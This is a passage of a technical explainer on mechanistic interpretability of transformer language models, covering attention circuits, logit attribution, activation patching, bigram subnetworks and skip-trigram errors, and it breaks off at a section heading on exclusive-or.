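# How transformer language models build behaviour from simple circuits

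## Transformers and how their computations are taken apart

A transformer is a type of neural network that processes a sequence of items in parallel and passes information between their positions. It is the dominant architecture for language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. In basic training, these models learn to predict what comes next in a text. Training adjusts a model's weights, often many billions of numbers, to improve its predictions, without anyone writing rules for how to make them. The resulting procedure is encoded in the weights, with no explanation of how it works. In the field of mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to explain such procedures, usually in terms of circuits, which are sets of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

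### From text to prediction

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token comes next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the next token is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08.

To predict the next token, the model first looks up a vector for each token in a table, the embedding matrix W_E. The network's layers then process these vectors. Finally, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the vector at the last position ("for") into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores, called logits, can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore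 leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. The logit for "all" is higher than the logit for "the" by ln(0.44/0.33), or about 0.29.

Loss measures how bad a prediction was, and training lowers its average. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, measured in nats. The loss is 0.82 nats if the text continues with "all" and 2.53 nats if it continues with "that". A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats on every prediction.

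### The residual stream

Between embedding and unembedding, each token position carries a running vector, the residual stream. A standard layer has two parts. Its attention heads bring in information from other positions, and its feed-forward layer (also called an MLP) then processes each position separately through a large set of neurons. Both parts read the running vector, compute something, and add the result back. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, this unrolls into a plain sum. After the last layer, the vector at any position is

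x_final = x_0 + (sum of all head outputs) + (sum of all feed-forward outputs),

where x_0 is the token's embedding.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, but a later component can read what any earlier one wrote to it. The stream's vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head typically works with 64 or 128. Two heads can therefore write to separate subspaces and barely interfere with each other. Information stays in the stream until a later component removes it by adding its negative.

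The sum makes the model easier to take apart. Unembedding is a matrix multiplication, and multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and adding the results. The logit of "all" is therefore also a sum, with one term from the embedding of "for", one from each head and one from each feed-forward layer. Layer normalisation complicates this split because it rescales the vector before it enters each component and again before the unembedding, by a factor that depends on the whole vector. But on a given prompt the factor is a single number, and once it is known the split is exact.

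### What one attention head does

Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. A head starts by computing a query vector W_Q x_i for the position it is working on and a key vector W_K x_j for that position and every earlier one. The dot product of query and key scores how well the two match. Softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and these weights form the attention pattern A:

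A = softmax over j of (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j), usually after division by the square root of the head's dimension.

At "for" the head has five weights to distribute, over "So", "long", "and", "thanks" and "for" itself. Suppose it puts 0.9 on "thanks". It then takes a value vector W_V x_j from each position, averages these by weight, and sends the average through an output matrix W_O. What it adds to the residual stream at position i is

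output_i = sum over j of A_ij · W_O W_V x_j,

so that nine tenths of the mixture comes from the vector at "thanks".

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that these four matrices act only in two pairs. The product W_Qᵀ W_K, which they call the QK circuit, determines which positions the head attends to. The product W_O W_V, the OV circuit, determines what the head writes when it attends to a position. The head can be written as (A ⊗ W_O W_V) · x, where A mixes across positions and W_O W_V acts on each position's vector separately. Most of their models had 12 heads of 64 dimensions and a residual stream of 768, so each product is a 768-by-768 matrix that can pass at most 64 independent directions.

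A thought experiment in the same work shows how separate the two sides are. If a model made only of attention layers is run once to record every attention pattern, then run again with those patterns held fixed, its logits on the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because all the nonlinearity was in computing A. Popular pictures of attention patterns can therefore mislead, since they show only the QK side. A head with nothing to match often attends to a default token where its value vector is small, so a bright spot in the picture may mean that the head moved almost no information.

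### Reading weights and splitting logits

The most direct way to study a head is to multiply its matrices together. For a first-layer head, multiplying the OV circuit by W_E on one side and W_U on the other gives a table of how much attending to each token would raise or lower the logit of every possible next token. Computing the table requires no prompts, so it covers inputs that no experimenter thought to try. However, the table is large, with 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The method also stops working when the path includes a feed-forward layer, because the neurons' nonlinear response can't be reduced to a matrix product.

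Direct logit attribution works on a particular prompt instead. It takes what each component actually added at the final position and measures how far that pushes towards one token and away from another. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) contains the exact formula. Let w be the difference between the unembedding vectors of tokens y and y′ (times the normalisation's learned gain), e the embedding, a_i the head outputs, m_l the feed-forward outputs, and ρ the root mean square of the final vector. Then

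logit(y) − logit(y′) = (w·e + Σ w·a_i + Σ w·m_l) / ρ.

Analysts hold ρ at its measured value, as in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), so that the contributions add up. This is harmless when the terms are used only to describe how the total breaks down. Using a term to predict what would happen without its component is an approximation, because removing the component would also change ρ.

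For example, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) measured how much feed-forward layers and attention contributed to a word's logit after a model was told not to produce that word. When the model obeyed, the late feed-forward layers raised the logit by 9.7 and late attention lowered it by 1.2. When the model failed, those feed-forward layers raised it more, by 12.4, and attention lowered it somewhat less, by 0.8.

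The logit lens, a related method, applies the unembedding to the whole residual stream at an intermediate layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the lens shows the depth at which an answer becomes visible, while direct logit attribution identifies the components that write it.

The score measures only direct contributions, so it credits the last component that wrote the answer and gives little or no credit to a head that only prepared information for a later head. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) lists the ways the score can mislead. A later head may amplify what an earlier one wrote, or cancel it and even reverse the sign of the earlier head's true effect. If a head's output points towards the answer only after a feed-forward layer has transformed it, no linear readout of the head will detect that contribution.

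### Ablation and activation patching

Finding out what a component causes requires interfering with it. Ablation removes the component's contribution by replacing its output with zero or with its average over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside the network. If the loss rises or the model stops giving the right answer, the model needed that component on those prompts.

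Ablation is blunt because it removes everything the component carried, and it can put the network into a state unlike any that occurred in training. It can also understate a component's importance, because some models contain backup heads that take over when the usual ones fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that such backups restored about 70% of the lost effect, so ablating a head that normally adds 1 logit may lower the logit by only 0.3.

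Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an activation with the one that the same component produced on another prompt, rather than deleting it. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, gives a simple example with three runs. In the first, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the experimenter stores the activations. In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation with the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", the stored activation carried information about which landmark the sentence is about.

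The choice of prompts determines what patching locates. Both sentences are in English and ask for a location, so components that handle only those aspects behave alike in the two runs, and patching does not identify them. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate the representation of the language instead. A contrast between "is in the city of" and "is in the country of" would locate the choice of attribute.

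Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing the metric or the method for corrupting a prompt could lead to different interpretations. Heimersheim and Nanda put most trust in the logit difference between the right and a wrong answer, which suits a network whose components add their outputs together. By contrast, the same increase of 2 logits may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference can still mislead, because a patch that only damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and look like an improvement.

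### Needed or enough

Patching can run in two directions. Putting a part's activations from a corrupted prompt into a normal run shows whether that part is necessary, since the model's behaviour breaks if it is. Putting the part's normal activations into a corrupted run shows whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour.

Heimersheim and Nanda show how corrupting activations differs from restoring them, using an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that detects the combination raises the logit of "Prize". Suppose the corrupted prompt consists of random words. Corrupting either the head or the neuron in the normal run stops the circuit from producing "Prize". In the corrupted run, restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back, because its activation already includes the effect of the earlier steps,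 but restoring only the head doesn't, because "Peace" is still missing. *PatchLens* takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was elsewhere, which would wrongly rule out the head here. Conversely, corruption can mislead when parts are redundant. If either of two heads can do the job, corrupting only one changes nothing, so both seem unnecessary.

To test whether a whole circuit is sufficient, researchers keep its components as they are and replace the activations of everything outside it with those from a corrupted or otherwise neutral run. Barez and colleagues express necessity and sufficiency as fractions of normal performance. Suppose a model favours the right answer by 4 logits. If ablating the circuit cuts that margin to 1, necessity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. If the circuit alone produces a margin of 2, sufficiency is 2/4 = 0.5. Their survey finds that circuits typically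 explain 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour and are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, so a circuit that passes one test can't be assumed to pass the other.

### Features instead of neurons

All these methods need parts to work on, and single neurons are often a poor choice because many respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, in which a model packs more features into its activations than it has dimensions. Each feature is a direction in activation space that represents some describable property. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network meant to recover these features. It learns to rebuild an activation vector h as a sum of directions from a large dictionary, under a penalty that keeps only a few of them active at a time. Researchers then label each direction by looking at the texts that activate it most. To show that the model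 uses a feature, they also have to change it and see the expected change in behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that many extracted features may have no causal role, and that superposition itself is still a hypothesis for large models. Transcoders are similar to sparse autoencoders, but they approximate the computation of a feed-forward layer instead of describing a single vector.

### The small models that came first

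Elhage and colleagues developed their framework on models with at most two layers, at a time when GPT-3 had 96. They also left out biases, the constants that a layer adds to its results. In principle this loses no generality, because an extra dimension that always equals one can replace them. They kept layer normalisation in the trained models but omitted it from the equations, because most of it can be folded into neighbouring weights, leaving a scaling factor that varies with the input.

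Elhage and colleagues took the drastic step of dropping the feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. With a residual stream of d dimensions, a layer's four attention matrices have about 4d² entries across all heads, while a feed-forward layer with 4d neurons has 4d² weights for reading from the stream and another 4d² for writing to it. They called the omission a major weakness and expected attention-only analysis to cover even less than the remaining third of a normal model, because many heads interact with feed-forward layers.

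Small models show what each added attention layer makes possible. A model with no attention layers can use only "for" to predict what follows "So long and thanks for", so it learns bigrams, or which token tends to follow which. One attention layer adds skip-trigrams, so an earlier "thanks" and the current "for" can together make "all" more likely. If the text also contained "thanks for nothing" earlier, a model with two attention layers can find the previous "for", identify the token that followed it, and make "nothing" more likely. This is called induction, and it generally takes two layers because a head in the second layer has to use the output of a head in the first.

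## Predicting the next token from the current one

A transformer with no layers has only two steps left. It looks up the current token's vector in W_E and multiplies that vector by W_U to get the logits. Together the two steps amount to one matrix,

T = W_U W_E,

whose entry T_ba is the logit of next token b when the current token is a. The model has no other input, so it makes the same prediction every time a occurs, whatever came before. Let P(b|a) be the share of a's occurrences in the training text after which b comes next, and let q(b|a) be the probability that the model gives to b. The average loss after a is

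−Σ_b P(b|a) ln q(b|a) = −Σ_b P(b|a) ln P(b|a) + Σ_b P(b|a) ln [P(b|a) / q(b|a)].

The first sum on the right depends only on the text, so training can't change it. The second sum is never negative and is zero only when q equals P. The best possible logits are therefore ln P(b|a) + c_a, where c_a is any constant, since adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. Elhage and colleagues write that the optimal W_U W_E approximates the bigram log-likelihoods.

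### A table for three tokens

Take a log of traffic-light readings with a vocabulary of three tokens. The counts show how often each token came next:

| Current token | Next "green" | Next "amber" | Next "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "green" | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| "amber" | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| "red" | 80 | 10 | 10 |

Each row holds one probability of 0.8 and two of 0.1, whose natural logs are −0.22 and −2.30. Logits of 2.08 and 0 give the same probabilities, because they differ from the logs only by a constant. A model with this table has a loss of 0.64 nats, compared with 1.10 for guessing uniformly among the three tokens.

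Whether a model can store the table depends on the width of its residual stream. With d dimensions, the product W_U W_E has rank at most d. If d is 1, each token has one input value and one output value, and the logit for a possible next token is its output value times the current token's input value. The best fit gives "green", "amber" and "red" output values of −1, 0 and 1, and input values of 0, 1.34 and −1.34. After "amber", the model then predicts "red" with probability 0.75, "amber" with 0.20 and "green" with 0.05, which is roughly right. After "green", it gives each token a probability of one third. The output value for "amber" lies between the other two, so no input value can make "amber" the most likely token, and the loss rises to 0.82.

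Two dimensions are enough to store this table exactly, because the free constant in each row makes up for the missing dimension. In general, a model's log-probabilities across all contexts form a matrix of rank at most d + 1, a limit that *onóna* (2026) cites by its usual name, the softmax bottleneck.

Real models have far fewer dimensions than they have tokens in their vocabularies. The smallest GPT-2, for example, has 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A full bigram table for that vocabulary would have about 2.5 billion entries, but most of them don't matter much. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) counted about 130 million distinct bigrams in a large web dataset, and only about 33 million of them occurred more than five times.

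This compression still leaves errors. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examined a one-layer transformer with 4,096 tokens and 256 dimensions. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to the logits raises the logit of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Other parts of the model outweigh it, for instance when the model predicts the final "E" of "ACETYLCHOLINE". The weight's effect on the output probabilities is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective weights from "IN". The largest entries of a table read from the weights can therefore be by-products of compression.

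### The direct path in larger models

Every transformer contains the term W_U W_E, because the residual stream carries the token's embedding to the unembedding. This direct path can affect only bigram statistics, and in a larger model other components can supply some of them. Suppose "Obama" should get a logit 6 higher after "Barack" than it gets on average, and some later layer already adds 2 to every surname after a first name. Training then pushes the direct path towards supplying the other 4. Elhage and colleagues describe the term as a kind of residual, which often covers pairs like "Barack" and "Obama" that no general rule of grammar predicts.

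They also warn against treating the unembedding as the inverse of the embedding. If it were, the direct path would predict that every token is followed by itself. *Representational Capacity* (2026) compared each token's input and output vectors in several models with separate embedding and unembedding tables, and found the two vectors largely orthogonal.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, extracted bigrams from the weights of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-7B without running it on any text. They used only paths from embedding to output that skip attention and pass through at most one feed-forward layer. At the start of training, the top pairs were nonsense such as "ICUirling". Sensible pairs such as "at least" replaced them, and the top ten settled after about 200,000 of 555,000 steps. The score of "make sure" was still rising at the end, long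 after the loss had nearly levelled off. The method ignores position and rewrites the network without strictly approximating it, so the scores show which pairs these paths favour but not how much the full model relies on them.

### When one table serves for both input and output

Some models tie their embeddings, using the same table to embed and unembed tokens, with W_U = W_Eᵀ. This saves memory, especially in small models. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, calculate that the two tables make up 73.4% of the parameters of the smallest Pythia model, which doesn't tie them. GPT-2 and Qwen3 models up to 4 billion parameters tie their embeddings, but larger Qwen3 models and Llama 3 don't.

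With tied embeddings, the direct path is W_Eᵀ W_E, and its entry for tokens a and b is the dot product of their embedding vectors. This gives "a then b" the same score as "b then a", although bigram frequencies depend on order. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives the example that " The" often follows a full stop, while a full stop rarely follows " The".

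Softmax allows some asymmetry because it divides by a different total Z_a for each current token a. If s is the shared logit, then P(b|a) = eˢ/Z_a and P(a|b) = eˢ/Z_b, so the two probabilities can differ by the factor Z_b/Z_a. These factors cancel around a loop, so a tied model with no layers must give the cycle green–amber–red–green the same probability as the reverse cycle. In the traffic-light data, the two probabilities are 0.8³ = 0.512 and 0.1³ = 0.001. Tying also makes a token's logit for itself the squared length of its vector, so these logits are on average at least as high as those between different tokens, even though repeats are rare in the data. A tied model does best on this table by giving every token a probability of one third, however many dimensions it has. Normalisation and position vectors loosen these constraints in real models but do not remove the mismatch.

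A layer between the two tables removes the mismatch. If it acts roughly like a matrix M, the path becomes W_Eᵀ M W_E, which needn't be symmetric. GPT-2 Small seems to depend on such a step. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes deleting the token embedding from the residual stream just after the first feed-forward layer added its output. The average loss on 3,000 web documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. The first layer had already read the embedding by that point, and neither the direct path nor any later layer needed the original.

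Tying also changes the vectors that the first layer receives. Lopardo and colleagues compared two training runs of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, one tied and one not. After a linear alignment, the tied table had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied output table and 0.53 with the untied input table. They attribute this to early training, when the shared table receives much larger corrections from the output end than from the input end. The two runs used different versions of the training data, but GPT-Neo's tied table was also more similar to Pythia's output table than to its input table.

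### Bigram subnetworks

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for the weights that make bigram predictions in trained Pythia and GPT-2 models of up to 1 billion parameters. They defined a bigram subnetwork as a subset of weights that reproduces bigram predictions when all other weights are zero.

To find one, they froze the model and trained a mask over it. Each weight gets a number that a sigmoid function maps to a value between 0 and 1, and the model runs with every weight multiplied by its mask value. Training adjusts the masks to minimise

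cross-entropy(bigram distribution, masked model's prediction) + λ · (average mask value).

The sigmoid becomes steeper during training, which drives each value towards 0 or 1, so by the end the mask either keeps or removes each weight. A larger λ leaves fewer weights. The mask does not cover the embedding, unembedding or normalisation parameters.

Chang and Bergen then compared surprisals, the losses on each token. For every model, the best subnetwork's surprisals correlated with those of the bigram distribution at above 0.95. The full Pythia 1B reaches only 0.632, because it also uses the rest of the context. The correlation levelled off at about 10 million active weights regardless of model size. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork with only 1.4 million active weights, 0.17% of those outside the embeddings, came close to that level, at 0.959. The subnetwork also keeps all of the roughly 200 million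 embedding and unembedding weights, which that percentage excludes.

More of these weights lay in the first feed-forward layer than in any other part of the model. In the fully trained Pythia 1B, feed-forward layers held 82.1% of the subnetwork and attention layers held 17.9%. Within attention, the matrices that determine what a head outputs held nearly twice as many of the weights as those that determine where it attends, as one would expect when the prediction uses only the current token.

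The subnetworks persist after the early phase of training when the full model's predictions resemble bigrams. In Pythia 1B, they matched bigrams best around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model did. They later became less compact. With 500,000 weights, they reached a correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000 but 0.919 at step 143,000. Chang and Bergen suggest that training partly reuses the same weights for more refined predictions.

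Ablation shows that the full model depends on its bigram subnetwork. Removing it raised the loss about as much as removing a slightly larger subnetwork that a mask had selected to preserve the model's normal output. Removing random weights, matched in number to the bigram subnetwork in each block, had almost no effect. Without its bigram subnetwork, GPT-2 large continued "This is a sentence that" with only line breaks. The damage goes well beyond bigram prediction, which suggests that later layers depend on what the subnetwork computes. The random weights were not matched for magnitude, so part of the difference may arise because the mask picks large weights.

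### The turn in the first layer

In the theory of small models, the direct path from input to output embeddings produces bigram predictions, but these results attribute much of that prediction to the first feed-forward layer. Chang and Bergen tested the direct path alone by keeping the trained input and output embeddings and removing all the layers between them. The correlation with bigrams was 0.628 in Pythia 1B and 0.305 in Pythia 160M. Pythia doesn't tie its input and output embeddings, so symmetry can't explain the shortfall.

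The results are compatible, because the theory describes the best table for a model that consists only of that table. In a deeper model, the embedding also has to give every later layer a useful description of the current token, and a vector that does this well may not point towards the next token. The first feed-forward layer can then convert it into one that does. This frees the embedding for other uses, but it doesn't widen the softmax bottleneck, because the layer's output passes through the same W_U.

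Chang and Bergen measured this conversion in the full models. Using 128,000 tokens, they fitted two linear maps at each layer, one from the residual stream back to the token embeddings and one forward to the final vectors. Linear maps stretch and rotate vectors, and the angles of a map's complex eigenvalues measure the rotation. Across the first layer of GPT-2 large, the median rotation needed to reach the final vectors fell from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees, while the rotation needed to get back to the embeddings rose from 0 to 56.2. The bigram subnetwork of Pythia 160M showed a similar change, with the rotation to the final vectors falling from 68.5 to 34.5 degrees. Random subnetworks of the same size showed a much smaller change.

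Two experiments by Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, also point to feed-forward layers. In one, they trained a two-layer transformer on sequences in which a trigger token was followed half the time by a fixed noise token and otherwise by a target that varied between sequences. The model learned to predict the noise token with probability about 0.5. When they removed the second feed-forward layer, it predicted the target with probability 0.98, so that layer had stored the fixed pair. However, they had frozen the embeddings at random values, which kept the direct path from learning the pair. In the other experiment, they lowered the rank of feed-forward weights in the trained model Pythia-1B. This reduced the probability of "the" after "Madrid is located in" from 0.499 to 0.027 and raised that of "Spain" from 0.079 to 0.300.

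### Could the mask create what it finds?

Choosing which weights to keep is a form of training. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) found a subnetwork of an untrained image classifier that performed as well as a smaller trained classifier. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021), Shen, Yao and colleagues got a transformer with random weights to translate by masking some of those weights. With pretrained embeddings, they reached up to 98% of a trained transformer's score.

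Chang and Bergen ran their search on random networks too. These are the correlations with bigram surprisals, where "embeddings" covers both the input and output tables:

| | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | GPT-2 small (retrained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.690 | 0.632 | 0.680 |
| Mask over trained weights | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Mask over random weights | 0.787 | 0.896 | 0.759 |
| Mask over random weights, trained embeddings | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
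| Trained embeddings, no layers | 0.305 | 0.628 | 0.680 |
| Trained embeddings, fitted linear map | 0.615 | 0.936 | 0.921 |

With trained embeddings, a mask over random layers does about as well as one over trained layers, so a high correlation doesn't show that training built a bigram circuit in the layers. Much of the information is in the embeddings, and in Pythia 1B and GPT-2 small a single linear map can extract most of it. These masks had no size penalty, and such masks typically keep about half the weights, so the table doesn't show whether random layers could do as well with only 0.17% of them.

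The location is weaker evidence than it seems, because even in a randomly initialised Pythia 1B, the mask selected mostly weights in the first feed-forward layer. Chang and Bergen suggest that the architecture and training objective may favour that layer from the start, possibly because earlier layers receive larger gradients.

The objection doesn't affect the rotation, which they measured in the full models without a mask. It also doesn't affect the ablation result, because removing random weights didn't cause the same damage. They also found that 38% of Pythia 1B's bigram subnetwork lay inside the subnetwork selected to preserve the model's normal output. This is 15 times the overlap expected by chance, but the same search method produced both subnetworks, which may explain some of the overlap.

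None of this shows that a full model forms a bigram prediction on its way to the final one, and Chang and Bergen don't claim that it does. The plain logit lens is unreliable in early layers. A version that first fits a linear map to each layer can show bigram predictions that the model itself didn't form, because the map can produce them from the embeddings alone.

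## One attention layer: patterns of three tokens

A model with no layers makes the same prediction after every "at", whether the sentence began with "keep" or "arrive". One attention layer lets earlier tokens change that prediction. Elhage and colleagues showed that the weights of a model with one attention layer and no feed-forward layer multiply out into tables over pairs of tokens. Together, the tables describe patterns of three tokens, such as "keep … at bay".

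### Expanding the model into paths

The model has three steps: embedding, attention and unembedding. With operations across positions to the left of each ⊗ and operations on vectors to the right, as before, they combine into

T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) · (Id ⊗ W_E).

Id is the identity, which changes nothing, and W_OV^h is the OV circuit of head h. The Id inside the middle bracket stands for the residual stream, which carries each vector past the attention layer. Multiplying out gives

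T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E).

Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion because each term corresponds to one route from the input tokens to the logits. The first term is the direct path, and each of the others passes through one head. A model with 12 heads therefore has 13 paths.

For a single prediction, let t_i be the current token, t_j an earlier token (or the current one) and c a possible next token. Then

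logit(c) = D[c, t_i] + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij · M^h[c, t_j],

where D = W_U W_E is the bigram table and M^h = W_U W_OV^h W_E is the head's OV table. M^h has one column for each token that the head might attend to. The attention weights A^h come from a second table, W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_E, where W_QK^h is the head's QK circuit. This QK table holds an attention score for every pair of current and earlier tokens.

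Suppose the text is "keep the noise at", and a head attending from "at" gives "keep" a score of 3 and the other three tokens, including "at" itself, a score of 0. Softmax then puts 0.87 of the attention on "keep". If the OV table has a 4 for "bay" in the column for "keep", the head adds 0.87 × 4, or about 3.5, to the logit of "bay". This multiplies the odds of "bay" by about 32 relative to any token whose logit the head doesn't change. Elhage and colleagues call such a pattern a skip-trigram and write it "A … B C", where A is the earlier token, B the current one and C the next. "Skip" refers to the gap between A and B, which can hold any number of other tokens.

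### Sixty billion entries

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each OV or QK table has 2.5 billion entries, so the 24 tables of 12 heads have 60 billion. A head with 64 dimensions in a residual stream of 768 has only 196,608 weights of its own, so the entries in its tables can't vary independently.

Elhage and colleagues searched the tables for their largest entries, but single entries can mislead. An entry may be zero only because another head already does the same job. Scores in the QK table also can't be compared between current tokens, because adding the same amount to every score for the current token "at" leaves the attention pattern unchanged. Elhage and colleagues compared understanding the model to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database, where the procedure is clear but nobody can keep all the contents in mind.

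### What the heads learn

Most heads in the one-layer models use much of their capacity for copying. The OV table raises the logit of whatever token the head attends to, and the QK table directs attention to tokens that could plausibly come next. For example, if "lambda" occurred earlier and the current token is "$\", which opens a LaTeX command, the head raises the logit of "lambda". Similarly, if "nbsp" (the HTML name for a non-breaking space) occurred earlier and the current token is ">&", the head raises the logit of "nbsp".

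Some copying compensates for quirks of the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The tokenizer may treat " Ralph" with a leading space as one token but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and make "alph" more likely as the next token. This is close to continuing an earlier pattern, which otherwise requires an induction head in a second layer.

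Other skip-trigrams hold facts or associations. An earlier "Israel" and a current "K" make "nes" more likely as the next token, as in "Knesset", Israel's parliament. In code, the tokenizer merges runs of spaces, so a single token can show how far a line is indented, and skip-trigrams can use this.

A few heads attend mainly by position. One attends to the current token or the one before it, almost regardless of which tokens they are. Elhage and colleagues' models add sine and cosine waves to the vectors that produce queries and keys, giving each position its own pattern. Moving one position back rotates this pattern by fixed angles, and W_QK can apply the same rotation to increase attention to that offset. The waves aren't added to the vectors that produce values, so position affects where a head attends but not what it writes.

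### Testing for copying with eigenvalues

Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of the OV table, M, to count copying heads without reading billions of entries. An eigenvector is a weighted set of tokens v that the table simply multiplies by a number λ, the eigenvalue, so Mv = λv. If λ is positive, attending to the set raises the logits of those same tokens. For example, v might have positive weights on plural words and negative weights on singular ones. Attending to a plural word then makes plural words more likely and singular words less likely.

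A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones, and the OV tables of untrained models looked like this too. Copying should shift the balance towards positive values. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, measures the balance as

score = Σ λ_i / Σ |λ_i|,

which runs from −1 to 1. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the sum. The calculation is also cheap. The products AB and BA have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so a 64-by-64 matrix can stand in for one with 50,000 rows and columns.

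By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in one of Elhage and colleagues' models were copying to a significant degree, which matched their own reading of the largest entries. However, positive eigenvalues don't guarantee that every token raises its own logit. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and this OV table:

| | Attending to "cat" | Attending to "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "cat" | −1 | −4 |
| Logit of "dog" | +2 | +5 |

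The matrix's eigenvalues are 1 and 3, so it gets the highest possible score. Yet the head makes "dog" more likely whichever token it attends to. This can happen because the two eigenvectors point in nearly the same direction instead of at right angles. The eigenvalues of any matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, here −1 + 5 = 4, so a positive total shows only that tokens raise their own logits on average.

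Elhage and colleagues still regard the test as strong evidence, because so many positive eigenvalues would be unlikely by chance. They also checked the diagonals directly and found mostly positive entries. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes a small attention-only model whose tables are easy to read. The model learned to output the largest token in a sequence. Its QK table gives larger tokens more attention, and its OV table has large positive entries along the diagonal, so the head attends most to the largest token and copies it.

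It is unclear what counts as copying. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that carried over a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. These heads help the model choose a pronoun or verb form, but they don't repeat a particular token.

### "Keep in bay" and "keep at mind"

Splitting a pattern of three tokens between two tables has a cost. For a given head, the effect of an earlier token a, current token b and next token c has the form

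f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) · f₂(a, c),

where f₁ is the attention from b to a and f₂ is the OV entry. No term depends on b and c together. Suppose a head gives "keep" 0.75 of its attention from "in" and 0.5 from "at", and its OV table has a 4 for both "mind" and "bay" in the column for "keep". It then adds these amounts to the logits:

| | Logit of "mind" | Logit of "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| After "keep … in" | +3 | +3 |
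| After "keep … at" | +2 | +2 |

When the head raises "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", it also raises "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Changing the OV entries doesn't solve the problem. With entries of 6 for "mind" and 2 for "bay", the head raises "mind" by 3 more than "bay" after "in", but also by 2 more after "at".

The direct path can partly correct the error, because its table depends on b and c together. If it lowers "bay" by 4 after "in", then "mind" beats "bay" by 4 logits after "keep … in", or odds of about 55 to 1. But the direct path doesn't depend on "keep", so it makes the same correction in "The van is parked in bay 6". If the right gap in texts without "keep" is only 2 logits, a direct path that produces that gap leaves odds of about 7 to 1 after "keep … in". Training therefore has to compromise between texts with "keep" and texts without it.

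Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in the tables. They thought the tradeoff was probably good for the model overall, but they didn't measure how much these errors increase its loss.

A second head can remove the error. *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, from the AI company Anthropic, examines skip-trigrams that share their first token but need different outputs. The researchers trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. When there were more of these incompatible patterns than heads, the models spread each pattern over at least two heads.

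The team didn't understand how this worked until it studied a simpler model with two heads, which it described that July in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023). Applied to "keep", the method is as follows:

- The first head always attends from the current token to itself. It adds 5 to "mind" after "in" and 5 to "bay" after "at".
- The second head attends to "keep" if it is present and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the current token and subtracts the same 5.

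The two heads cancel unless "keep" is present, in which case only the first head's contribution remains, and it is the right one for each preposition. Two heads can handle many such patterns without error, although the trained models divided the patterns between the heads instead of giving each head one clear role.

In this solution, the column for "keep" is empty in both OV tables, so neither table has a large entry from "keep" to "mind". The model still completes "keep in mind" correctly, but "keep" contributes only by drawing the second head's attention away from another token.

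### An exclusive-or in one layer

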